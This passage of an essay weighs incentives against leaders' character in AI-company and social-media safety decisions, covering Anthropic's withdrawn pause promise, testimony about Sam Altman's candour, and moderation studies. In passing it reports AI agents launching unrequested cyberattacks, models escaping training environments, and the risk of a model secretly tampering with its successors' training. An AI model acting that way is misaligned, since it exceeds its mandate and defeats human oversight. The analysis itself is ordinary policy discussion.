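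Amodei led Anthropic both when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, so a change of leader can't explain the withdrawal. The timing fits Hitzig's prediction about ads, that companies keep rules while they require little sacrifice and change them when they require a lot. It also fits Karnofsky's explanation that the company learned from a badly designed first attempt. The new policy hasn't stopped all safety work. One of its nonbinding goals was to develop an internal method for getting around Anthropic's safeguards that worked at least as well as everyone in the company's bug bounty program combined. Anthropic reached that goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

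### Amodei's race to the top

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agreed that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He had come to think that AI companies must slow down, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

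Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The other two proposals would also bind competitors, and Amodei argues that coordination would let companies slow down without giving up their commercial advantage. An incentive theorist would expect a sincere person in his position to propose this.

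Amodei also thinks competition can push companies toward safety, in what he calls a "race to the top." In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The pressure from candidates gives companies an incentive, but only because some researchers care enough about safety to choose their employer by it.

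There is some evidence that competition pushes AI companies toward safety. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months of its 2023 release. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and they think these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a written policy is easy to copy. The most demanding part of Anthropic's was the promise to stop, which it has since withdrawn, and Williams and Freund fear that competitors will use the withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

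Competition also seems to have pushed AI companies away from safety in those years. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' safety standards when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is then running two races at once and drawing its competitors into both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate," so he thinks this is a bad trade. He also suspects that some recruits praise the company's practices because they want to fit in.

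### Whether sincerity is enough

Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, accepts that AI leaders differ in character but expects incentives to outweigh character. He believes Amodei means what he writes. Still, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions," since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks all of the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and that Altman and Musk don't believe what they say the way Amodei does, but he wouldn't trust any of them to regulate the industry.

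The listing is an imperfect test because Amodei could reply that postponing it would have cost Anthropic a great deal without making any model safer. A better test would be a sacrifice that plainly slows the company down. Amodei announced one ten weeks after Karpf's article, saying Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The San Francisco Focal reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) also covered the decision in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

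Amodei called six weeks substantial, given how close the companies are. It is also a bigger step than it would have been a year earlier. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, so six weeks covers roughly the progress that used to take twelve. Anthropic did this alone, nine months after explaining why it couldn't promise to do so.

But outsiders don't know what the delay cost. Anthropic had completed its record listing less than two weeks before the announcement, so it no longer had to worry about putting off buyers. If it is short of computing power, as investors think, it can also sell some of the capacity it would have used for training. Under the rule in the opening section, the delay shows that W, the amount Amodei was willing to give up, was at least the cost of six weeks. It doesn't show whether he would accept the years of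 delay that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, or whether the company could survive them.

### The argument that customers demand safety

Mark Zuckerberg thinks the worry about AI companies racing is mistaken, because unsafe AI is a bad product. People won't use agents that don't do what they ask, he wrote in September, so "labs have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned." *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he gave Meta as an example, since it had delayed the release of Muse, its AI agent, over safety and security concerns without first asking other companies to do the same.

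Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument on the same day. He said that a company should pause and fix a product if it notices the product isn't safe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can." He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia makes more money when AI companies buy chips faster, though this doesn't mean his argument is wrong.

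He and Zuckerberg have found a weakness in the racing model. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. But an agent that can read your email and spend your money is worth very little if you can't trust it, so work on its safety can also win customers. If customers' preference for safer products offset half the disadvantage of taking precautions, both teams in the two-team example with no information would take full precautions, even with e at 1. More competitors might also help, because dissatisfied customers could switch to another company.

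Anthropic's success is probably the best evidence that companies don't have to choose between speed and safety. Few AI companies talk more about safety, yet in September Karpf described it as winning the race. Anthropic says it introduced its current protections against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, but it warned that this may not be true of the stronger protections later models need. Companies may have to choose between speed and safety when they need those protections, even if they don't now.

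The Muse delay is weaker evidence. It rests on Zuckerberg's own account, which omits how long the delay lasted and what it cost. He called the decision "clearly the right thing for people and for us." If delaying the product served both the public and Meta, a greedy chief executive and a conscientious one would both have done it, so the decision doesn't show which kind Meta has.

### When reputation works and when it fails

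A company's reputation keeps its products safe when buyers can see a defect and are harmed by it themselves. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows at once, complains and may switch to a competitor. Large businesses can test a product before buying it and demand compensation if it fails. Zuckerberg's argument is sound for problems like these, which companies would have good reason to fix under almost any leader.

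The argument that customers push AI companies toward safety is much less convincing when the harm falls on someone else. The victims of a biological weapon needn't be customers of the company whose model helped make it, and an AI that does exactly what its user wants can still be dangerous to everyone else. Customers may even resist the protections. Karnofsky writes that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with weapons sometimes block harmless requests too, which annoys customers, and that some ask for exemptions.

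Rare disasters are another problem. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage to outsiders, and the company could remove the risk for $50 million a year. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the fix is worth making. But the company has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and until one happens, customers will see the same clean record that a careful competitor has. If the company could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $20 million a year, so it would save money by skipping the fix.

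Buyers also can't punish a company for defects they have no way of finding. Anthropic's policy covers the possibility of a model inside an AI company secretly tampering with the training of its successors. A customer chatting with the finished product is unlikely to notice. Even the company's own specialists may not, and if they don't, pausing when a product proves unsafe, as Huang advises, would come too late.

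Some of the danger arises before there is a product for customers to reject. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the OpenAI models behind two hacks that summer had escaped from training environments.

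## The case that the leader's character decides

Before an AI model is released, the people best placed to stop something dangerous work inside the company or sit on its board, and the board relies heavily on the chief executive for information.

People who think character decides expect a leader's dispositions to determine what happens wherever a few people hold great power, the rules are weak and the decisions are new. An airline chief who wanted to skip engine inspections would face a regulator that can ground the fleet and decades of records on how engines fail, so a reckless chief and a careful one will usually both inspect. The head of a frontier AI company has far less regulation and evidence to guide decisions. AI companies largely write their own safety rules and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Their tests can also be inconclusive, which leaves someone to decide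 what an unclear result means.

On this view, dishonesty does more damage than other faults. If a leader is merely greedy, the board can overrule harmful decisions, a regulator can fine the company, and employees can refuse to do the work. But they can act only if they know what is happening, and a leader who is willing to lie can keep all of them from finding out.

How strongly a fine discourages harm depends partly on how honest a company's leaders are, because hiding the harm can lower the chance of having to pay. In an earlier example, a fix cost $500 million but avoided $400 million in expected penalties (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it), for a net cost of $100 million. If the leader can hide the harm well enough to cut that chance by three-quarters, the fix avoids only $100 million in expected penalties, and its net cost rises to $400 million. That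 is more than the $300 million that any leader of that hypothetical company could give up and stay in charge.

Hambrick and Mason set out upper echelons theory in *Upper Echelons* (1984), arguing that the backgrounds of a company's top managers partly predict its choices and performance. Executives' knowledge and values affect how they interpret a situation, which shapes their choices and, in turn, the company's performance. Values are hard to observe, so researchers use traits such as age and education as stand-ins, as TheoryHub's *Upper Echelons Theory* explains. In a later update, *Upper Echelons Theory* (2007), Hambrick made the stronger claim that executives' experiences, values and personalities "greatly influence" their interpretations. The size of the effect in practice is a statistical question, but the theory explains how two honest people could look at the same unclear test result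 and disagree about whether to release an AI model.

### What Sam Altman's colleagues reported

The best-documented case is Altman's. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he was back in less than five days. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people over a year and a half. Goldman (2026) confirms that duration in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

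Much of the documentary evidence came from inside OpenAI. In autumn 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, compiled about seventy pages of memos on Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drawing on Slack messages and personnel documents. The first item in one memo is "Lying," according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had come to a similar view and wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

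The allegation most relevant to safety dates from late 2022. Farrow wrote that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

Several of the same people soon testified under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued Altman, Brockman and the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the trial opened in Oakland in late April. Sutskever told the jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He thought Altman's conduct made it harder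 to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a better-than-human form of AI.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she thought he had told the truth, she said no. Musk's lawyer, possibly referring to the same episode, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the lawyer's account was true, so his opinion isn't evidence for it.

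Tasha McCauley, another former director, said dishonesty had weakened the board. OpenAI's nonprofit structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, she said, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The board had also heard that others at OpenAI were copying Altman's behavior. If so, his habits had spread into the company's culture, and firing him would not have ended them at once.

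Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can question the witness. The witness still needs firsthand knowledge, though. Murati could testify to what Altman told her, while McCauley's account of the culture was partly secondhand.

No official finding has settled whether Altman was honest. The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May because he had sued too late, which has no bearing on that question (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The law firm WilmerHale investigated after Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, but it released no written report. Techzine writes that six people involved thought the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency.

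### Altman's defense

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He spoke of "misunderstandings" with the old board and said he had not been trying to deceive it (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also disputes or doesn't remember several events in The New Yorker's article.

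In an April blog post, Sam Altman called himself "a flawed person" and regretted being "conflict-averse," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. Conflict aversion could explain some of what his colleagues saw. Someone who hates arguments may tell each person what they hope to hear without meaning to deceive anyone. This explanation is kinder than lying, but it is still about character, and the board would be just as badly informed.

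OpenAI responded by questioning Musk's motives. It called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI also argued Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it.

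Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, was one of several witnesses who rejected the claim that OpenAI had given up its safety commitments, according to MLex. He said that at a 2018 staff meeting he told Musk that his plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded reckless, and that Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, including Amodei, later gave Achiam a golden statue of a donkey's hindquarters with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety. Achiam has since left OpenAI, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026). His opinion deserves some weight because he was willing to challenge a powerful man over safety. But his story is about Musk's temper, and it doesn't contradict what Murati or Toner said about Altman.

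Altman has also questioned whether his character should matter so much. On the day The New Yorker's article came out, an interviewer asked why people should trust him. He answered that those who build AI need high integrity, but that people shouldn't "have to trust a single person to get every decision right," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*. He had been blunter before his firing, in remarks that Fast Company Middle East published. "No one person should be trusted here," he said, adding that it was important that the board could fire him.

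Altman is right that a good system wouldn't depend on one person's virtue. But his example of a check was the board, and his accusers say he withheld information from it. A former OpenAI researcher told The New Yorker that Altman tended to set up structures that constrained him on paper and later get around them, IBTimes UK reported. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of Altman, asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone about releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus says he wouldn't, and the question is just as hard to answer comfortably about another chief executive.

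### Whether the witnesses are rivals

Many of Altman's best-known accusers now compete with him. Amodei runs Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, Murati heads Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk has xAI. Some also stood to gain when the board fired Altman in 2023. Murati briefly became interim chief executive, and the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

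The dates weaken this objection. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the firing, and he had no rival company then. He also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so testimony that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost him about $70 million. Toner and McCauley don't run competing AI companies, though they lost their board seats when Altman returned and may resent it.

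Sutskever later regretted his part in the firing and supported Altman's return. But he testified that he did this to keep the company from being destroyed, and he still stood by the memo in court.

A bigger problem is that the witnesses had talked to each other. Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time," and Toner said the board's decision began when Sutskever confided in her. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who complained earlier, probably didn't get their opinion of Altman from the directors who later fired him. They left OpenAI in 2020, three years before Sutskever wrote his memos, and described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse," according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao cited by Fortune (2025). However, they had their own quarrel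 with OpenAI's leaders.

### Whether the argument is circular

People often infer a leader's character from the decisions it is supposed to explain. If the only evidence that Altman is careless about safety is that OpenAI released models quickly, his carelessness can't explain the quick releases. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence about him from another time or another kind of decision.

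Some of the evidence is hard to explain by incentives. Colleagues accused Altman of offering the same job to two people and of telling conflicting stories about who would appear in a livestream. Investors and competitors had no obvious reason to want either. Small, pointless lies can therefore reveal more about character than large, profitable ones.

Broken promises could also help distinguish the two explanations. If incentives decide, leaders should break promises mainly when keeping them is expensive, whereas a dishonest leader will also break some that cost little to keep. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Techzine reported that, according to four employees, the team got 1% to 2%. Either explanation fits this case, because computing power is scarce and expensive.

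Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Telling them beforehand would have had almost no downside, so the failure to do so looks more like a matter of character. But Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to mention. His announcement at the time, which the programmer and blogger Willison has republished, described ChatGPT as "an early demo."

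Another way to avoid the circle is to look at what people said before they had an AI company to promote. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) does this in reply to cynics who think AI leaders talk about catastrophe to raise their stock price or get rules that shut out competitors. He points out that Amodei was already discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead.

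Alexander adds that people without a stake in these companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Others risked money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo could have lost about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

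Amodei's 2017 hope for cooperation closely resembles his 2026 proposals for companies to slow down together, which is good evidence that he means what he says. Holding a view for nine years, through a huge change in fortune, shows character. A sincere leader is likely to keep warning people, pay for safety work that the company can afford, and ask for rules that bind competitors too.

Sincere fear of AI doesn't make a leader likely to stay out of the race. One leader who feared an AI arms race in 2017 now runs one of the leading companies in it. Fear can even be a reason to race, if a leader thinks that rivals would do something terrible with powerful AI. Such a leader has the high enmity toward rivals that makes teams cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and so can be more dangerous than one who doesn't much mind who wins.

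Alexander also repeats a story from The New Yorker that supports both sides. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI companies might avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" By Alexander's account, Amodei then led a safety faction against Brockman's business faction, and Brockman usually won. Amodei and Brockman wanted different things while working at the same company with the same funding, so their characters must have influenced what they wanted. But the side that promised more money tended to get its way, as we would expect if incentives decide.

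### What an honest leader would have done differently

The disputed decisions at OpenAI are the hardest test of the character view, because an honest person in Altman's job would have had the same investors and competitors. The table compares what witnesses or reporters say happened with what such a person would probably have done.

| What reportedly happened | What an honest leader would probably have done |
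| --- | --- |
| Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved a model's features | Reported the missing approvals and let the board decide whether to wait |
| He told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board | Sent the model for review or openly asked for an exemption |
| OpenAI gave the superalignment team 1–2% of its computing power after promising 20% | Promised less or announced the cut, perhaps without giving the team any more |
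| It disbanded two safety teams in 2024 | Possibly the same |
| It raised money through a for-profit company | Much the same |

Honesty makes the clearest difference in the first two rows. Waiting for a review might have delayed a release, but nothing suggests that it would have threatened the company or Altman's job. If the allegations are true, these cases support the character view, because another plausible leader could have acted differently under the same pressure. Even so, honesty would only have returned the decision to the board or the reviewers, who might have let the release go ahead.

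Keeping the safety teams would have required a leader who cared more about their work, since an honest leader could still have closed them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of the teams, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that its mission would be difficult to achieve without the teams' work.

Altman said only the for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Campbell acknowledged that commercial products need enormous computing power but said the mission didn't necessarily need it. A leader who agreed with her might have kept OpenAI smaller, which would probably have given it less influence over how others built AI.

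One trial exhibit shows Altman being candid with the board about a decision driven by competition. In an email of October 1, 2022, he said he wanted to release a model soon, "before Stability [AI] or someone else does." He added that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. Willison published the passage in July. An entirely honest leader could have sent the same email, and the release would have been just as hurried.

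Character also affects which incentives work. Altman has said that he has enough money and wants an interesting life and "impact," and Techzine reports that he once told a former employee that power motivated him, not money. Musk's lawyers, however, pointed to OpenAI's dealings with Stripe, Cerebras and Helion, companies in which Altman has a financial stake. If he mainly wants money, large fines should influence him. If he mainly wants power, he might accept a fine but give way to a regulator who could block a release or remove him.

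## Whether platforms earn more by tolerating harm

The case for incentives holds only if the safer choice costs the company money overall (C above zero in the earlier rule), because even a chief executive who cared only about money would make a safer choice that paid for itself. It isn't obvious that *content moderation*, which means removing, hiding or demoting what users post, costs a platform money overall, because abuse drives some users away but holds the attention of others.

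### How much an ad-funded platform would remove

*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is revenue. People's extremeness, x, is spread evenly from 0 (the mildest) to 1 (the most extreme). Each person gains v from reading and αx from posting, so more extreme people enjoy posting more. But each post more extreme than their own annoys them, and the more extreme it is, the more it annoys them.

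The platform chooses a cutoff y and removes everything above it. The people who write those posts leave. Anyone milder gets the following from using the platform, and stays if the total is at least zero:

αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

Advertisers pay the same amount for every user, so an ad-funded platform picks the cutoff that leaves it with the most users.

Suppose v is 0.32. If the platform removes nothing, the cutoff y is 1, and the mildest person gets 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18 and leaves. With a cutoff of 0.8, the mildest person gets 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, which is just enough to stay. A stricter cutoff would lose users without gaining any, because even the mildest person already stays.

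Whether the cutoff is worth having depends on α, which measures how much the value of posting rises with a person's extremeness. If α is 0.2, everyone milder than 0.43 leaves an unmoderated platform, and 57% of people use it. The cutoff drives out the most extreme fifth but brings back all the mild people, so the share rises to 80%. If α is 1.5, most people enjoy posting enough to put up with what they have to read. An unmoderated platform then keeps 88% of people, and the cutoff would lower the share to 80%. The cutoff leaves the share unchanged when α equals √(2v), which is 0.8 in this example.

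Liu and colleagues also worked out what a platform would do if it charged a subscription, and what a planner would do who wanted the greatest total benefit for users. Their formulas give these results when v is 0.32:

| α | Share using a free platform that removes nothing | Share if it removes posts above 0.8 | Ad-funded platform removes | Subscription platform removes | Best for users as a whole |
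| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 57% | 80% | posts above 0.80 | posts above 0.46 | removing posts above 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 80% | posts above 0.80 | nothing | removing nothing |
| 1.5 | 88% | 80% | nothing | nothing | removing nothing |

In the top row, moderation down to 0.8 has a negative cost, so even a leader who cared only about profit would do it. Moderating further, to 0.67, would make users better off in total but would lose the platform about 16% of its users and its revenue. A leader's character could make a difference only at that last step.

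In the middle row, the ad-funded platform removes posts even though users as a whole would be better off if it didn't, because it aims to maximize the number of users rather than their total benefit. Liu and colleagues find that both types of platform moderate in some cases where the planner wouldn't, but when an ad-funded platform moderates, it is always more lenient than the planner.

The model provides little support for subscriptions, which critics of advertising often recommend. A subscription platform either removes a lot of content so that it can charge mild users for a pleasant place, or removes nothing and charges the most extreme users for access. When α is 0.2, the ad-funded platform achieves about 94% of the greatest possible total benefit and the subscription platform about 86%, even if the fees count as a benefit to whoever receives them.

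Liu and colleagues compared the written policies of 103 social media platforms with these predictions. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms that relied on ads tended to have less restrictive policies than those that charged users. The pattern fits the model, but other differences between platforms might also explain it, such as whether a site is a professional network or serves political outcasts.

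Executives often blame lapses in moderation on imperfect software, which Liu and colleagues found an ad-funded platform may prefer even if perfect software is free. In their model, imperfect software misses some extreme posts and removes some mild ones. With perfect software, every user above the cutoff leaves. With slightly worse software, some of them stay because enough of their posts survive, and advertisers pay for them as they do for other users. If the software gets much worse, the mild users leave and revenue falls. A subscription platform always gains from better software because it can charge more for it.

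This result holds only when people don't much mind having their posts removed. If they mind a lot, mistaken removals drive away too many mild users, and the ad-funded platform also wants perfect software.

In 2019, Zuckerberg said Facebook would spend 5% of its revenue, or $3.7 billion, on moderation. That figure is weak evidence about his character, because in the model a company that cared only about ads would also moderate up to a point. The model also suggests that not every harmful post makes money.

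But in the model, extreme posts harm only the people who read them, so neither the platform nor the planner counts violence that a post leads to against someone who has never used the platform. Liu and colleagues also assume that a user who stays for five minutes is worth as much to advertisers as one who stays for two hours, which leaves out the main worry about engagement, that platforms earn more when users stay longer.

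### Six weeks without toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether toxic posts keep people on a platform for longer. In July 2022 they recruited 742 adults in the United States, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what participants saw and did. For the next six, it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants.

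The extension hid any text that scoring software predicted more than three in ten people would call toxic. Toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. About 7% of posts and comments were hidden. The posts below moved up to fill the gaps, and the platforms' own algorithms didn't adjust.

Participants who no longer saw toxic posts spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of about 9%, and about 7% less time on YouTube. Time on Twitter didn't change significantly. If toxic posts make people leave discussions, hiding them should have kept people around. Participants also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter. An index combining time, clicks, posts, ads and other measures of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and kept its main conclusions.

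The effect on the index is small, and the evidence for it is less solid than the headline result suggests. A narrower index that the researchers had registered in advance fell by only 0.032 standard deviations. The result for the three platforms together is only marginally significant when the margin of error is calculated more cautiously. The participants were also heavy desktop users, and the extension couldn't hide anything on their phones.

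The cost of this to a company is even less certain. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at about $440 for all their participants over the six weeks. On Facebook, 2.3 fewer ads per user per day, at the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand, would mean a loss of about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 a year. For 100 million such users, the loss would be $560 million a year, an amount Zuckerberg could easily give up without losing his job.

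But these participants saw fewer than nine Facebook ads a day in their browsers, and most people use the app. Losing 27% of all its ad revenue would cost Meta about $17 billion a quarter at its 2026 size, or about half of its capital spending. The experiment is decent evidence that C is above zero for hiding toxic posts, but it provides very little evidence about whether C is above D, the most a leader could give up and stay in charge.

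The participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social networks and messaging sites where the extension hid nothing, with most of the increase on social networks such as Reddit. This nearly matched the drop in their time on Facebook and YouTube combined. A platform that hides toxic posts when its competitors don't may therefore lose users to them, much as a careful team can lose to a rival in the racing model. If every platform hid toxic posts, people would have fewer places to go for them, and each company would probably lose less.

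Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, conclude that toxic content drives engagement and that promoting it is therefore profitable. Stalinski also worked on the experiment, but this conclusion goes further than the experiment's results. Nobody in the experiment promoted any content, and six weeks may be too short to find out what is profitable.

Short tests can understate how much an annoyance drives people away. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners to the music service Pandora into nine groups that heard different numbers of ads, with the highest group hearing more than twice as many as the lowest. Over 21 months, the ads reduced listening about three times as much as a one-month test would have suggested. If toxic posts also drive people away gradually, Haugen could be right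 that a less toxic Facebook would eventually earn more.

### Whether advertisers would pay more for cleaner surroundings

A platform that shows fewer ads can still earn more if advertisers pay more for each one. Liu and colleagues exclude this possibility by holding the price per ad fixed. In the toxicity experiment, Facebook would have needed to charge about 37% more per ad to make up for the ads it no longer showed, and Twitter only about 6% more. An advertiser might well pay 6% more to avoid appearing next to a racist rant, but a 37% premium is much less plausible.

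After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about what their ads would appear beside. The average price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as anecdotal evidence that advertisers don't react much to toxicity, since the fall was small by historical standards and soon reversed.

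That conclusion seems too quick. A 61% fall in price for a year would cost Twitter far more than it could gain from showing 6% more ads. But nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to toxic posts, because Musk changed many other things at the same time. The price may have recovered because advertisers stopped worrying, or because the worried ones left and the rest didn't mind. We can't tell which from the price alone, because it doesn't show how many ads Twitter sold.

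Advertisers can also react only to what they notice. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite 2024 research that found advertisers were unaware of misinformation near their ads.

### Why engagement is a poor measure of benefit

One defense of toxic posts is that people evidently want them, since users spend less time on a platform without them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this reasoning in a second experiment, with 4,120 Americans recruited online. Participants practiced copying out social media posts, with some copying a toxic post and others a milder version of it. In one pair, the writer expressed hatred of Black people or, in the milder version, of Mondays. In the other, the writer insulted someone with a swear word or, in the milder version, called them "very misguided."

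Each post had a link to its comments. Participants earned nothing for opening it and it took up their time, but those shown a toxic post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open it, compared with an average of 34%. The hateful post accounted for most of the difference. The profane post had a small effect that could have been due to chance.

The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to copy out 100 more posts. If people clicked on toxic posts because they enjoyed them, those who had copied one should have accepted less. Instead, those who had copied the hateful post asked for about 62 cents more than those who had copied the mild version, where the average was roughly $13. They also rated the posts they had seen much less entertaining, at 24 out of 100 compared with 35. Copying the profane post made no difference to how much people asked for, and they found it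 slightly more entertaining than its polite version.

Curiosity can explain this. Someone may dislike seeing a hateful remark and still want to know whether anybody answered it. More such posts would then increase that person's engagement while making them worse off. The 62 cents is weak evidence because the difference is no longer statistically significant when participants from a pilot study are excluded. The abstract of the May 2026 revision mentions curiosity but no longer mentions welfare. The gap in entertainment is larger and harder to dismiss.

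A chatbot's flattery could also bring people back without helping them. But these experiments were all on social media posts, so they don't measure what an AI company would lose by making its chatbot flatter people less.

Hiding toxic posts may not even be safer for the people who would have read them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among users who no longer saw toxic posts, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was about 12 percentage points higher. Hiding a similar amount of harmless content at random had no such effect.

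The most likely explanation is loneliness, which also increased. People can still learn from a friend or neighbor's nasty post what those around them are arguing about, and those who can't see it are left out. The harm was larger for people whose feeds came mostly from peers and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around a topic.

Those participants could no longer see arguments that their friends could still see. If a platform removed the same posts for everybody, nobody would be left out, so the effect on loneliness might be smaller or disappear. The researchers point to evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes. Moderation could therefore make some readers a little more miserable while protecting the people whom the posts attack, so a leader who sincerely wanted the safer choice would have to decide whose safety to put first.

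### When the ads themselves do the harm

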